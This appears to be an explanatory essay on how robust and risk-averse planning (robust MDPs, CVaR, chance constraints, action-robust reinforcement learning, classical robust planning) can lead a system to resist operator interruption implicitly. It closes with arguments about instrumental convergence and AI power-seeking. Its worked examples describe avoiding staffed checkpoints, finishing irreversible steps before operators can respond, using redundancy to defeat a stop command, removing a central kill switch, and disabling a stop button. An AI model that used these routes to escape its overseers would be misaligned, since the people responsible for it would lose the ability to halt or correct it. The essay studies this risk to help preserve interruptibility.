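# Robust and Risk-Averse Planning as Implicit Resistance to Interruption

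## Robust planning, disturbances and interruption: the terms

Robust planning is the study of how to choose actions whose results hold up when conditions differ from the forecast, such as when a wheel slips, a cart stands in the corridor, or a radio link drops. A machine that plans this way may choose plans that the people in charge of it can hardly stop, even though its model of the world represents neither those people nor a shutdown. This could happen if their interventions reach the machine by the same routes as the disturbances, because protection against the disturbances would then also work against the interventions.

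In a video that the robot maker Boston Dynamics released in February 2018, a four-legged robot called SpotMini tries to open a door while a man with a hockey stick tries to stop it. The Independent's *Boston Dynamics robot fights back against armed man to open door* describes the man dragging the robot backwards as it struggles, arm outstretched to hold the door. When he lets go, it steps back into position, turns the handle and walks through. Crowe (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*, reprinted the company's description, which says that a person drives the robot up to the door and gives a "GO" command, after which it works without help. The company credits the robot's success to an "ability to tolerate and respond automatically to disturbances like these", and so classes a person's deliberate pull as a disturbance. The man was testing the robot, and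 nobody in the video tries to withdraw the command, so the video is not evidence that operators lose control of such robots.

### Planners and their models

A *planner* is a system that searches a model of the world for actions that reach a goal or lower a cost. Its *world model* consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities it uses. The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process (MDP), and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an introduction to it.

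For an office robot that delivers mail, a state might be the robot's position, and an action might be "take the corridor" or "take the long way round". For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each step also has a cost, such as the minutes it takes. Grand-Clément uses rewards instead, and notes that changing the sign converts one to the other. A *policy* is the rule that selects actions. It may depend on everything the system has observed so far, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state.

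A step with a low immediate cost may lead to a state from which every continuation has a high cost, so the planner has to weigh the immediate cost against the cost of what is likely to follow.

A model of this kind does not represent causes separately. If the corridor is sometimes impassable, the model needs only the probability and length of the delay. It works equally well for choosing a route whether the delay comes from a cart, a wet floor or a colleague who holds the robot back.

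### Four criteria for choosing a plan

Let $Z$ be the total cost of a run of $N$ steps:

$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c_t(s_t,a_t)+c_N(s_N),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the last term is a charge for the state in which the run ends. $Z$ is random, since the same policy can meet a clear corridor one day and a blocked one the next. The planner needs some way to compare one spread of possible totals with another.

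**Expected cost.** The planner minimises the average cost, $\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[Z]$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $P$ the model's transition probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) say in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that this is by far the most common choice in robotics, but they doubt that it suits dangerous work. For example, a passenger would not be satisfied to know only that a driverless car does not crash on average.

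**Worst case over an uncertainty set.** Transition probabilities usually come from past data and contain errors, and the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, therefore replaced the single estimate with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate probabilities, the *uncertainty set*. The planner then solves

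$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[Z].$$

In a shorter version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe this as a game between the controller and nature, with nature as the player who drives the cost up. The opponent is a device of the mathematics, and no one need have hostile intentions. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, adds an independence assumption called rectangularity: the opponent's choice of probabilities at one state and action does not restrict its choices later. Under that assumption the planner can work backwards from the end of the run. With $v_t(s)$ for the worst expected cost still to come from state $s$ at step $t$,

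$$v_t(s)=\min_a\Big[c_t(s,a)+\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

For each action, the planner finds the probabilities in the set that give the rest of the run the highest expected cost, and adds that cost to the action's immediate cost. It then takes the action with the lowest total. Nilim and El Ghaoui found uncertainty sets for which this takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary method.

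More generally, a *robust planner* picks the plan with the best result under the worst disturbance in a stated set. Majumdar and Pavone use "worst case" more strictly, to mean the single worst outcome. They remark that a car that planned this way to avoid ever crashing would never leave the garage. The robust MDP instead averages over outcomes, using the least favourable probabilities in its set, so its caution depends on how wide a set the designer chooses.

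**Conditional value at risk.** CVaR is the average cost over the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use the definition

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_w\Big\{w+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-w,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the mean cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it tends to the maximum cost. A planner that minimises CVaR for some $\alpha$ below 1 is a *risk-averse planner*. It gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Chow and colleagues also prove that CVaR equals the worst-case expected cost when the total modelling error is limited, which ties risk aversion closely to robustness.

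**A chance constraint.** Here the designer sets a minimum probability of success, and the planner looks for the cheapest policy that meets it:

$$\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success})\ge 0.95.$$

Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019), in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, apply such a limit to the chance that a robot arm collides with something. Majumdar and Pavone consider the method suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. Its weakness is that it ignores how bad the failures are.

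The criteria can lead to different choices of route, as in this invented example. The mail robot's corridor takes 5 minutes when clear and 25 when blocked, and the estimated probability of a blockage is 0.10. The long way round always takes 8 minutes.

| Criterion | Corridor | Long way round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | Corridor |
| Worst expected cost, blockage probability from 0.05 to 0.20 | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | Long way |
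| CVaR over the worst fifth of trips | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | Long way |
| Probability of arrival within 10 minutes, at least 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Long way |

The choice depends on the settings as well as the criterion. For instance, the robust planner leaves the corridor only if its set includes blockage probabilities above 0.15.

### Disturbances, interruptions and channels

A *disturbance* is any event outside the planner's choice that can delay, divert or end the plan. Dai and colleagues similarly define a disturbance for robots as an unexpected change to the task goals, the environment or the robot's state. Their severe disturbances include a strong external force, an obstacle that moves into the robot's path and a change of goal. A person therefore causes a disturbance when she pushes the robot or gives it a new task. The robot need not resist her, though, because Dai and colleagues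 want a planner to respond to severe disturbances by adjusting the plan.

An *operator* is a person with the authority to stop, pause or redirect the system, and an *interruption* is an operator's act that replaces, pauses or ends what the system is doing. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave interruption a formal definition. They use an "interruption operator" in the mathematical sense, a function that turns one policy into another:

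$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The function $I(s)$ flags the states that call for interruption, such as when someone has pressed a red button or the robot has reached the edge of a cliff. In a fully flagged state, where $I(s)=1$, the fixed interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ chooses the action with probability $\theta_t$. The agent's own policy $\pi$ chooses it the rest of the time. The interruption policy might halt all motion or move the robot back from the edge.

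Orseau and Armstrong stress that $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption takes hold once a person has pressed the button, not the probability that she presses it. It therefore belongs to the agent rather than to the environment. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the shutdown counts as part of the environment, it becomes one more transition, with a probability of one half, and staying indoors becomes the better choice. Orseau and Armstrong treat the shutdown as part of the agent so that it doesn't bias learning in this way. The standard algorithm Q-learning already avoids this bias, but its relative Sarsa has to be modified to do so.

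Their definition assumes that the stop command gets through. In a physical machine, the command needs a *channel*, the physical or digital route by which an event affects the plan. Examples include a corridor, a radio link and a process signal, which is a message from an operating system telling a running program to end. Faults can affect the plan through the same channels. A person can halt the mail robot by standing in the corridor, but a cart in the same place would also halt it, and interference can break the radio link that carries a stop command.

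### Four ways to deal with a disturbance

A planner can deal with a disturbance by avoiding the place where it occurs. The mail robot does this when it takes the long way round. If its supervisors can reach it only in the corridor, the detour also keeps it away from them.

Hardening makes the machine or the plan better able to withstand a disturbance without changing the route. SpotMini braces itself against the pull on its tether and, in Crowe's words, tugs harder on the door. A second radio, or a program that keeps running through a brief loss of signal, would also be hardening. How much this hampers an operator depends on which actions it makes harder. A better grip on the floor stops a person from dragging the robot but not from switching off its power.

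A planner can also finish early. If the corridor tends to fill with carts at noon, the robot can make its delivery at eleven, or start with the step that can't be reversed. *Preemption* means finishing, or taking an irreversible step, before an operator can respond. The operator's command may then work but arrive too late to change the outcome.

A machine that accepts a disturbance instead lets it happen, then works out how to continue from its new situation. *Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (Beetz and Grosskreutz, 2011) describes a robot office courier with plans of this sort, which it calls interruptible. A navigation plan must first obtain control of the wheels, so that no two processes steer at once, but a higher-priority process can take control at any time. When the plan detects the loss, the current pass through its loop ends,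 and the next pass computes a new route from the robot's new position. The loop repeats until the robot is close to its destination.

Such a plan is robust in the ordinary sense. Beetz and Grosskreutz report that the navigation programs they model ran for more than 93 hours in a crowded museum, while a planning module revised the plans about 3,200 times without a deadlock. The robot achieved this without preventing higher-priority processes from taking control of its wheels.

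Avoidance, hardening and preemption can each leave an operator without an effective way to step in. Acceptance need not, but the courier example has two limits. First, another part of the robot's own software interrupts its plans, such as a routine that works out where the robot is after it has lost track, rather than a person with a reason to end the task. Second, the plan resumes after the interruption, just as SpotMini went back to the door as soon as the man released it. Beetz and Grosskreutz imagine a household robot that stops cleaning to answer the telephone and then continues exactly where it left off, which is what its owner wants after a call. An operator who wants the cleaning to end for good needs a command that cancels the goal as well as the current movement.

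### Representation, effect and two kinds of resistance

A planner is *confined in representation* if its model contains only specified variables, such as positions, times and the state of a door. A plan is *confined in effect* if its execution changes only the things that the model describes. The mail robot's planner may be confined in representation even though the robot scuffs the floor and makes people step aside on its rounds. An engineer can check the variables by reading the model, but she has to look at the world where the plan runs to check its effects.

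El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a thought experiment in which such an outside effect falls on an operator. Two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. The cars learn from a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. Adam's brake still works and his car is technically under his control, but he can no longer use the brake to respond to snow on the road. The rewards are based on speed and distance, but the effect is on Adam's willingness to act. These cars have learned from earlier interruptions, so the example does not show what a planner without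 that experience would do.

A planner shows *explicit resistance* when it represents interruption in its model and acts to avoid it for that reason. *Implicit resistance* occurs when a plan makes interruption less likely or less effective, although nothing in the model represents interruption. Neither idea appears in the robust-planning papers, which are about error in the transition probabilities. Applying their definitions to operators is an inference from those papers.

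The mail robot can illustrate both implicit and explicit resistance. Suppose that half of the recorded blockages in the corridor were supervisors stopping the robot to inspect it. The model contains only the figure of 0.10 and the length of the delay. The supervisors' stops are included in that figure, but no variable separates them from the carts, and the planner would take the same detour if every blockage had been a cart. The detour is therefore implicit resistance. A second planner might have a state called "held by a supervisor", with a penalty attached, and take the same detour to avoid that state, which is explicit resistance.

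The two robots would look the same to an observer unless the supervisors acquired a radio switch that worked throughout the building, so that the detour no longer kept either robot out of their reach. Once its model included the switch, the second planner would have a reason to look for a way around it. The first planner would have no such reason unless the switch shared a channel with some fault.

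## The formal case that a plan robust to faults is robust to its operators

The argument can be made with an invented example, in which a courier robot has two routes across a large building. The route past a staffed desk takes 10 minutes, but on one trip in ten a delay adds another 20. The route through a service tunnel always takes 13 minutes. The desk staff are the robot's operators, and they can stop it only there. In the log, seven in ten delays come from carts, spills and stuck doors, and the other three are staff stopping the robot. The planner's model includes only a delay's length and its probability of 0.1, not its cause.

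### The desk and the tunnel

The desk route takes 12 minutes on average, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. The tunnel takes 13, so a planner that minimises expected time sends the robot past the desk.

A cautious planner evaluates routes by their bad trips. Half of the worst fifth of desk trips are delayed and take 30 minutes, and the other half take 10, so the CVaR is 20 minutes. The worst trip takes 30 minutes. Only 90% of desk trips arrive within 15 minutes, which rules out the desk if the designer requires 95%. The tunnel always takes 13 minutes, which meets the deadline. A planner using any of these three criteria therefore chooses the tunnel, where the staff cannot stop the robot.

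The staff's own stops make up part of the delay figure, but the delay probability would still be 0.07 if they had never stopped the robot. The table gives each criterion's choice with all the delays, with the faults alone, and with the staff stops alone.

| Criterion | Chooses the tunnel if the delay probability is above | All delays (0.10) | Faults only (0.07) | Staff stops only (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
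| Expected time | 0.15 | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| CVaR over the worst fifth | 0.03 | Tunnel | Tunnel | Tie |
| Arrival within 15 minutes, at least 0.95 | 0.05 | Tunnel | Tunnel | Desk |
| Worst single outcome | 0 | Tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel |

With only the faults, all three cautious planners still take the tunnel. The carts and spills are enough to move the robot out of the staff's reach, so the detour is a case of implicit resistance.

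The first row shows that caution isn't necessary for this, since a planner that minimises expected time would also leave the desk if delays affected more than 15% of trips. Caution lowers that threshold to 3% under CVaR and to any positive probability under the strict worst case. The result also depends on the tunnel being safe, and a tunnel that could trap the robot would change the comparison.

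The staff lose more than the three stops per hundred trips recorded in the log, because they could have stopped any of the hundred. In exchange, the planner gets a route that is one minute slower on average but has no bad days.

### How CVaR enlarges a rare delay

CVaR has a second form, called the dual, which shows how a rare event comes to dominate the choice. As Chow and colleagues write it, in terms of costs,

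$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

Here $\xi$ gives each possible outcome a weight that multiplies its probability, and the second condition makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking the maximum puts as much weight as the conditions allow on the worst outcomes. With $\alpha=0.2$, no weight can exceed five.

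On the desk route, the delay gets the full weight, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the probability of an ordinary trip falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The average is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 minutes, as before. The planner acts as if bad outcomes were up to five times as likely as in the log. Since the model doesn't separate the staff's stops from other delays, the planner chooses a route as though the staff stopped the robot on 15 trips in a hundred instead of 3.

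Over a longer run, the factor of five applies to the trip as a whole. In the proof by Chow and colleagues that ties CVaR to a worst-case expected cost, an adversary may alter the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of its multipliers along any sequence of states cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. If the first delay on a trip uses up the whole factor, a second delay keeps its ordinary probability. The rectangular uncertainty sets of robust planning have no such shared budget, so the adversary can choose the worst allowed probabilities at every step. Chow and colleagues regard that as very conservative.

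The difference matters for a route with several staffed points. Suppose the courier had to pass three desks, each with an independent 0.1 chance of a 20-minute delay. The CVaR of the total delay over the worst fifth of trips would be about 23 minutes. A robust planner that allowed for a 0.5 chance of delay at every desk would use an expected delay of 30 minutes, so it would accept a longer detour than a CVaR planner to avoid the desks.

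Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that works backwards through the dual form to find the plan with the lowest CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed with a small counterexample that the algorithm can fail to find that plan, however finely it divides the risk levels. The dual form still gives the right value for a plan fixed in advance. The courier commits to a route at the start, so the figures of 20 and 13 are still correct.

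In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the failure to the method's evaluation of a plan, which can be better than the plan's true CVaR. A planner built on this algorithm may therefore underestimate how bad its bad cases are. Whether it avoids its operators depends on the plan the algorithm returns, not on the criterion alone. Hau and colleagues note that a different method, which tracks the total reward so far, does not have this fault.

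### Finishing before anyone can respond

Staff cannot reach the robot while it is in the tunnel. Moving quickly can also keep them from intervening, by leaving them too little time to act, and this can happen even if the log records no operator actions.

Suppose the courier has to empty a storeroom. It can carry one box at a time, which takes 10 hours, or tow a trailer, which takes 2. Faults that end the job arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.05 an hour. A job that lasts $T$ hours then succeeds with probability

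$$\Pr(\text{success})=e^{-0.05\,T},$$

which is 0.61 for the 10-hour plan and 0.90 for the 2-hour plan. If the two plans are otherwise equal, the planner should take the trailer. An operator who needs 4 hours to notice the job and respond could still halt the slow plan with 6 hours of work left. She never acts on the fast one, because the storeroom is already empty.

This happens even if the planner isn't risk-averse, as long as it prefers success to failure. Requiring high reliability makes the pressure stronger. At this fault rate, a plan of exactly 4 hours succeeds with probability 0.82, so any requirement above 0.82 excludes every plan that lasts long enough for the operator to step in. In a building with 0.01 faults an hour, the requirement would have to exceed 0.96 to have the same effect. More frequent faults therefore lead to shorter plans, which give operators less time to step in.

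The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose the storeroom job has two parts. Shredding old files takes 1 hour and earns 8 points when complete, and shelving the rest takes 9 hours and earns 2. If the robot shreds first, its expected score is 0.95 × 8 + 0.61 × 2, or about 8.8 points. If it shelves first, the score is about 6.1. The planner starts with the shredding because a fault in the fifth hour would then lose only the 2 points for shelving. The operator who arrives in the fourth hour can stop the rest of the shelving but cannot recover the shredded files.

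This effect depends on how the designer scores the job. If the robot earned points only for completing all ten hours of work, the order of the steps would not affect its chance of success, so the planner would have no reason to put the irreversible step first.

### Two copies and one stop command

A planner can also make a plan more robust by duplicating a step. Suppose the courier service sends two robots with copies of the same document, and each fails to arrive with probability 0.1. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01, a tenth of the risk with one robot.

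If a member of staff stops one robot, the other carries on, and the document still arrives nine times in ten. To prevent the delivery, she has to know there are two robots and stop both. If each stop command gets through with probability 0.9, independently of the other, she succeeds with probability 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a single robot. With three robots, the probability would fall to 0.73.

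The arithmetic assumes that the robots fail independently, so the planner has a reason to remove anything that could stop both at once. Suppose the staff can halt the whole fleet through a central dispatcher, which crashes on 2% of trips and strands every robot. The document then fails to arrive with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03, compared with 0.01 without the dispatcher. A designer or planner who cares only about delivery would do without it, and the staff would lose the one switch that reaches both robots. If the dispatcher never crashed, this reason for removing it would disappear.

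### Interruption as an adversary with limited control

The examples so far depend on particular routes and particular numbers. A more general result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards. Some researchers in that field train policies to cope when the system does something other than what the policy chose. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a problem in which, at each step, the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses the action most of the time, but with a fixed probability an adversary's policy $\pi'$ chooses it instead. With $\rho$ for that probability, the actions follow the mixture

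$$(1-\rho)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\rho\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

The robust value of a policy, $V_\rho(\pi)$, is its expected return against the most damaging adversary. The agent looks for the policy with the highest robust value. Tessler and colleagues show that this problem is a special case of the robust Markov decision process, and that some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state.

Tessler and colleagues connect the adversary to "abrupt interruptions such as a sudden push". In a second version, the adversary adds its own push to every action, which they compare to a constant force or to a robot that is heavier than expected. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to medicine, where a system recommends drugs and the patient may forget a dose, take too much or refuse. This framework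 treats a refusal, which is the patient's decision about her own treatment, as an error in carrying out the policy.

Liu and colleagues give the rule for computing the best robust policy, working backwards from the last step:

$$V(s)=(1-\rho)\max_a Q(s,a)+\rho\min_b Q(s,b),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ plus the expected robust value of what follows. The first term is the agent's best action and the second is the adversary's worst.

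None of these authors applies the result to operators. The following derivation does so by combining their definition with Orseau and Armstrong's formula for interruption. In that formula, the interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ takes over in state $s$ with probability $\theta_t I(s)$. Suppose this probability never exceeds $\rho$. Then the interrupted policy can be rewritten as

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+\big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi=(1-\rho)\,\pi+\rho\,\pi',$$

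$$\text{where}\quad \pi'=\frac{\theta_t I(s)}{\rho}\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+\Big(1-\frac{\theta_t I(s)}{\rho}\Big)\pi .$$

The policy $\pi'$ is a legitimate adversary, because it is itself a mixture of two policies. The operator is therefore one of the adversaries that the robust value already allows for, and she can do no more damage than the worst of them:

$$\text{expected return under interruption}\ \ge\ V_\rho(\pi).$$

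The robust value is a lower bound on the expected return under any operator who interrupts no more often than $\rho$, whatever she makes the system do when she interrupts. Robust training picks the policy with the highest such bound, using no information about operators.

A small example shows how an agent raises its worst-case score. Suppose the courier robot can cross an open hall or a narrow passage, and one move decides the result. In the hall the best move earns 10 points and the worst earns 0, because the robot can roll down a ramp. In the passage the best move earns 9.5 and the worst earns 7, because the walls limit how far the robot can go wrong. With $\rho=0$ the robot prefers the hall. With $\rho=0.1$ the hall is worth 9.0 points and the passage 9.25, so it prefers the passage. This choice also reduces how much someone who took the controls for that one move could lower its score,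 from 10 points to 2.5.

This result is narrow because the floor applies only to the return, as the designer has defined it. An operator may want to halt a robot because it is about to damage something that doesn't affect its score. If she succeeds, she prevents the damage, and the floor only means that the robot's score will not fall much on average.

A permanent stop also falls outside the guarantee. It requires control at every remaining step, but the model makes a fresh draw at each step, so with $\rho=0.1$ the adversary keeps control for five steps in a row with probability 0.00001. Orseau and Armstrong's formula shows the same limit. Once someone has pressed the button, $I(s)=1$, and El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that $\theta_t$ should then rise towards 1 so that agents do respond. No $\rho$ below 1 covers that rise. The floor therefore concerns brief interventions at unpredictable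 moments, such as a shove or a few seconds of manual control.

An exception arises if one of the agent's own actions is irreversible, such as switching itself off. The adversary chooses from the same list of actions, so it can then end the run in a single turn. With $\rho=0.1$, an agent exposed to this at every step is still running after five steps with probability 0.59, and after ten with probability 0.35. The floor holds for shutdowns at that rate, but it is low, and the obvious way to raise it is to finish in fewer steps.

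Designers may want action-robust training even if they expect no interference. In simulated robot tasks, Tessler and colleagues found that the policies withstood sudden disturbances and changes in mass, and also performed better without any disturbance. A team could adopt the method for the extra performance alone and, as a side effect, get a policy with better worst-case performance when its operators interfere.

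### Plans that no listed event can break

The methods above all use probabilities, but classical planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, has a version of robustness without them. *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) defines a robust plan as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever events occur along the way. Researchers in this field call the source of these events "nature", which may act at random and needs no goal.

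The definition keeps track of every state that the world could be in. Let $E$ be the list of possible events, and let $\delta_E(S)$ be all the states that any finite sequence of those events can reach from the states in $S$, including $S$ itself. Let $\gamma(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a plan $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that starts in state $s_0$,

$$S_0=\delta_E(\{s_0\}),\qquad S_i=\delta_E\big(\{\gamma(s,a_i): s\in S_{i-1}\}\big).$$

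The plan is robust if the agent can carry out each action $a_i$ in every state of $S_{i-1}$, and if every state of $S_n$ satisfies the goal. The courier's move past the desk requires a clear passage, which an event on the list can block. The plan through the tunnel has no such step. The test gives the same result whether blockages happen on one trip in ten or one in ten thousand, and whether a cart or a person causes them.

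Chrpa and Karpas's main example is an underwater vehicle that collects samples while ships pass overhead. A ship that moves onto the vehicle destroys it. A robust plan avoids shipping corridors or crosses them only where the water is deep enough to dive. The ships' crews may well have reasons for where they go, but the model treats the ships' movements as natural events.

Chrpa and Karpas tested 18 planning problems of this kind, some of them about service robots with fragile loads. An ordinary planner that ignored the events happened to produce a robust plan for eight of them, while their method found robust plans for all 18. Those 18 plans contained 317 actions in total, about 7% more than the ordinary planner's 297. In these problems, at least, protection against every listed event required few extra actions, much as it took the courier only an extra minute.

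Newer methods calculate more exactly how far the outside parties can reach. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) gives the ships a limited supply of fuel. A ship with three units cannot reach the far end of its corridor, so the vehicle can cross there safely. The earlier method did not account for fuel and wrongly reported that no robust plan existed. In another test, the agent has to reach its goal without being bitten by dogs on leashes of fixed length. The planner works out how far each dog can go and keeps the agent just outside that distance. If the dogs were staff who could halt a robot only near their desks, and the model recorded their presence as blocked squares, the same calculation would find a path just beyond the staff's reach.

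The guarantee covers only the listed events. Suppose a designer adds a stop button to the courier's model, with an event that can switch the fact "enabled" to false at any time. If every movement requires "enabled" to be true, no plan that includes movement is robust, and the planner reports that the task is impossible. It can find a plan only if the model includes an action that can disconnect the button while the robot is stopped, and another that can switch "enabled" back on. This follows from the definition, although Chrpa and Karpas do not discuss stop buttons. Such a plan would be explicit resistance, because the model represents the stop and the plan disables it.

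If the designer leaves the button off the list, the planner has no reason to disconnect it. The plan is then robust in the formal sense, and the button still stops the robot. The operator keeps control because her action isn't on the list, but she loses it if that action works through something that is. For example, Chrpa and Karpas mention emergency instructions that someone might want to check still work during a power cut. A procedure that works without mains power also works after an operator has switched the power off at the wall.

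The designer can choose which disturbances a plan must withstand. The plans of Dai and colleagues, for instance, have to withstand only small ones, such as noise in the motors and sensors, and not an operator changing the goal.

An agent can carry out a robust plan, in Chrpa and Karpas's sense, without observing its surroundings, which is useful for an underwater vehicle. It also means that the plan has no step at which a person's signal could change what comes next, unless a separate part of the machine detects the signal. However, Chrpa and Karpas prefer such plans partly because people can understand a fixed sequence of actions more easily than a policy. An operator could read the whole plan beforehand and refuse to start it.

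### When the argument applies

A plan that guards against faults will resist operators only if their interventions are connected to what the planner guards against, and the data can supply that connection. Suppose faults delayed 2% of trips past the desk and staff stops delayed another 3%. If the log includes both, the CVaR of the desk route over the worst fifth of trips is 15 minutes, and the planner chooses the tunnel. If the staff stops are left out, the CVaR falls to 12 minutes and the planner chooses the desk route. The staff's interventions therefore cause the detour, even though the model doesn't distinguish them from delays caused by carts. Labelling them in the log would let the designer treat them differently.

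This effect requires that operators have intervened before. As Godbout and Durand point out, the weights in the dual form of CVaR multiply probabilities, so they have no effect on events to which the model assigns zero probability. A kind of intervention that has never happened, and that resembles nothing in the log, therefore has no influence on the plan.

A robot can learn to avoid its operators without any data about them if the carts and spills it avoids are on the route past their desk. Even if the staff have never stopped the robot, the carts and spills alone send it through the tunnel, so it doesn't pass the desk when someone there first needs to stop it.

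A separate radio stop that works everywhere in the building breaks this connection. Suppose the staff use the radio for the same 3% of trips, with the same 20-minute delay, whichever route the robot takes. The CVaR is then 20 minutes for the desk route and 16 for the tunnel, so the CVaR planner still takes the tunnel, but the staff can stop the robot there as easily as anywhere else. A planner that considers only the worst outcome switches back to the desk route, because the worst trip by the desk takes 30 minutes and the worst through the tunnel now takes 33.

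The radio helps less against speed and redundancy. An operator who takes four hours to notice a two-hour job will be too late even with a radio, unless it also alerts her sooner. If the service sends two robots, both need receivers. The radio must also stay independent of the faults the planner guards against. If the tunnel walls block the signal, or the designer asks for a plan that continues through a lost connection, the stop command again shares a channel with a fault.

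## The general case: reliable plans leave less for others to decide

Several writers make a broader argument that does not depend on a shared corridor or radio link. Other people's decisions can upset a plan, so selecting plans for reliability tends to favor plans that depend on few such decisions. Most of these writers have in mind future AI systems that surpass people and understand that people might stop them, so they mainly predict explicit resistance. But their reasoning about reliability can also apply to a planner whose model contains no people.

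In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI to prefer plans that are more likely to succeed, whatever its goals. It would therefore prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a hundred years. It would also prefer plans in which other agents "make few or no relevant decisions".

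Each approval a plan needs is another step that can fail. Suppose a plan needs approval from ten people, each of whom independently approves with probability 0.95. All ten approve with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. A plan that needs only one approval gets it with probability 0.95. A planner could therefore prefer the second plan because it is more reliable, without wanting power over these people.

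But people also rescue plans. If a robot jams on one trip in ten and a passer-by frees it four times in five, the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%. A planner that accounted for this help would choose a busy route. Leaving people out makes a plan more reliable only when their decisions would spoil it more often than save it.

### Robustness as a kind of power

The supplement's title refers to the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival or money. Many writers add power to the list. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three notions of "power" in this context.

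*Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The President of the United States has a lot of it. *Goal robust power* means being in a good position to reach one particular goal under many circumstances. An agent has *goal agnostic power* when an observer who doesn't know what it wants thinks it likely to succeed across a wide range of possible goals. The presidency gives only moderate goal agnostic power, since it would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press.

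Levinstein and Rushing illustrate goal robust power with two people taking a bus to an airport. Only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She has more power in this sense because she can change her plan. A chess player who controls the centre also has this power, since the position helps her against many moves she can't foresee.

Levinstein and Rushing think capable agents will seek this kind of power, because an agent with a distant goal cannot predict everything that will happen on the way. Its plans have to survive "an uncooperative world", which includes accidents and opponents. They allow for exceptions, such as a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. Robust and risk-averse planners would rarely choose such a plan, because their criteria give so much weight to the likely failure.

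The traveller with taxi money is hard to stop because she has a second route, whereas the courier in its tunnel commits to a single route that nobody can block. If an official closed the bus line to keep her in town, she would take the taxi, just as she would after a breakdown. Levinstein and Rushing don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition, which covers unexpected events of any cause.

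Levinstein and Rushing are much less sure that goal-robust power leads to control of resources. That depends on the goal and on the agent's abilities, just as a car is useful only to someone who can drive. An agent that works backwards from its goal asks what must be true for it to succeed, then what must be true for that, and so on. This identifies only what the goal requires. They suggest that an AI that calculates digits of π, for example, might do better to make sure there is an economy that can produce chips, improve them and recover from disasters than to control the world's chip factories.

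On the other hand, an AI might try to take over if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain agnostic. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

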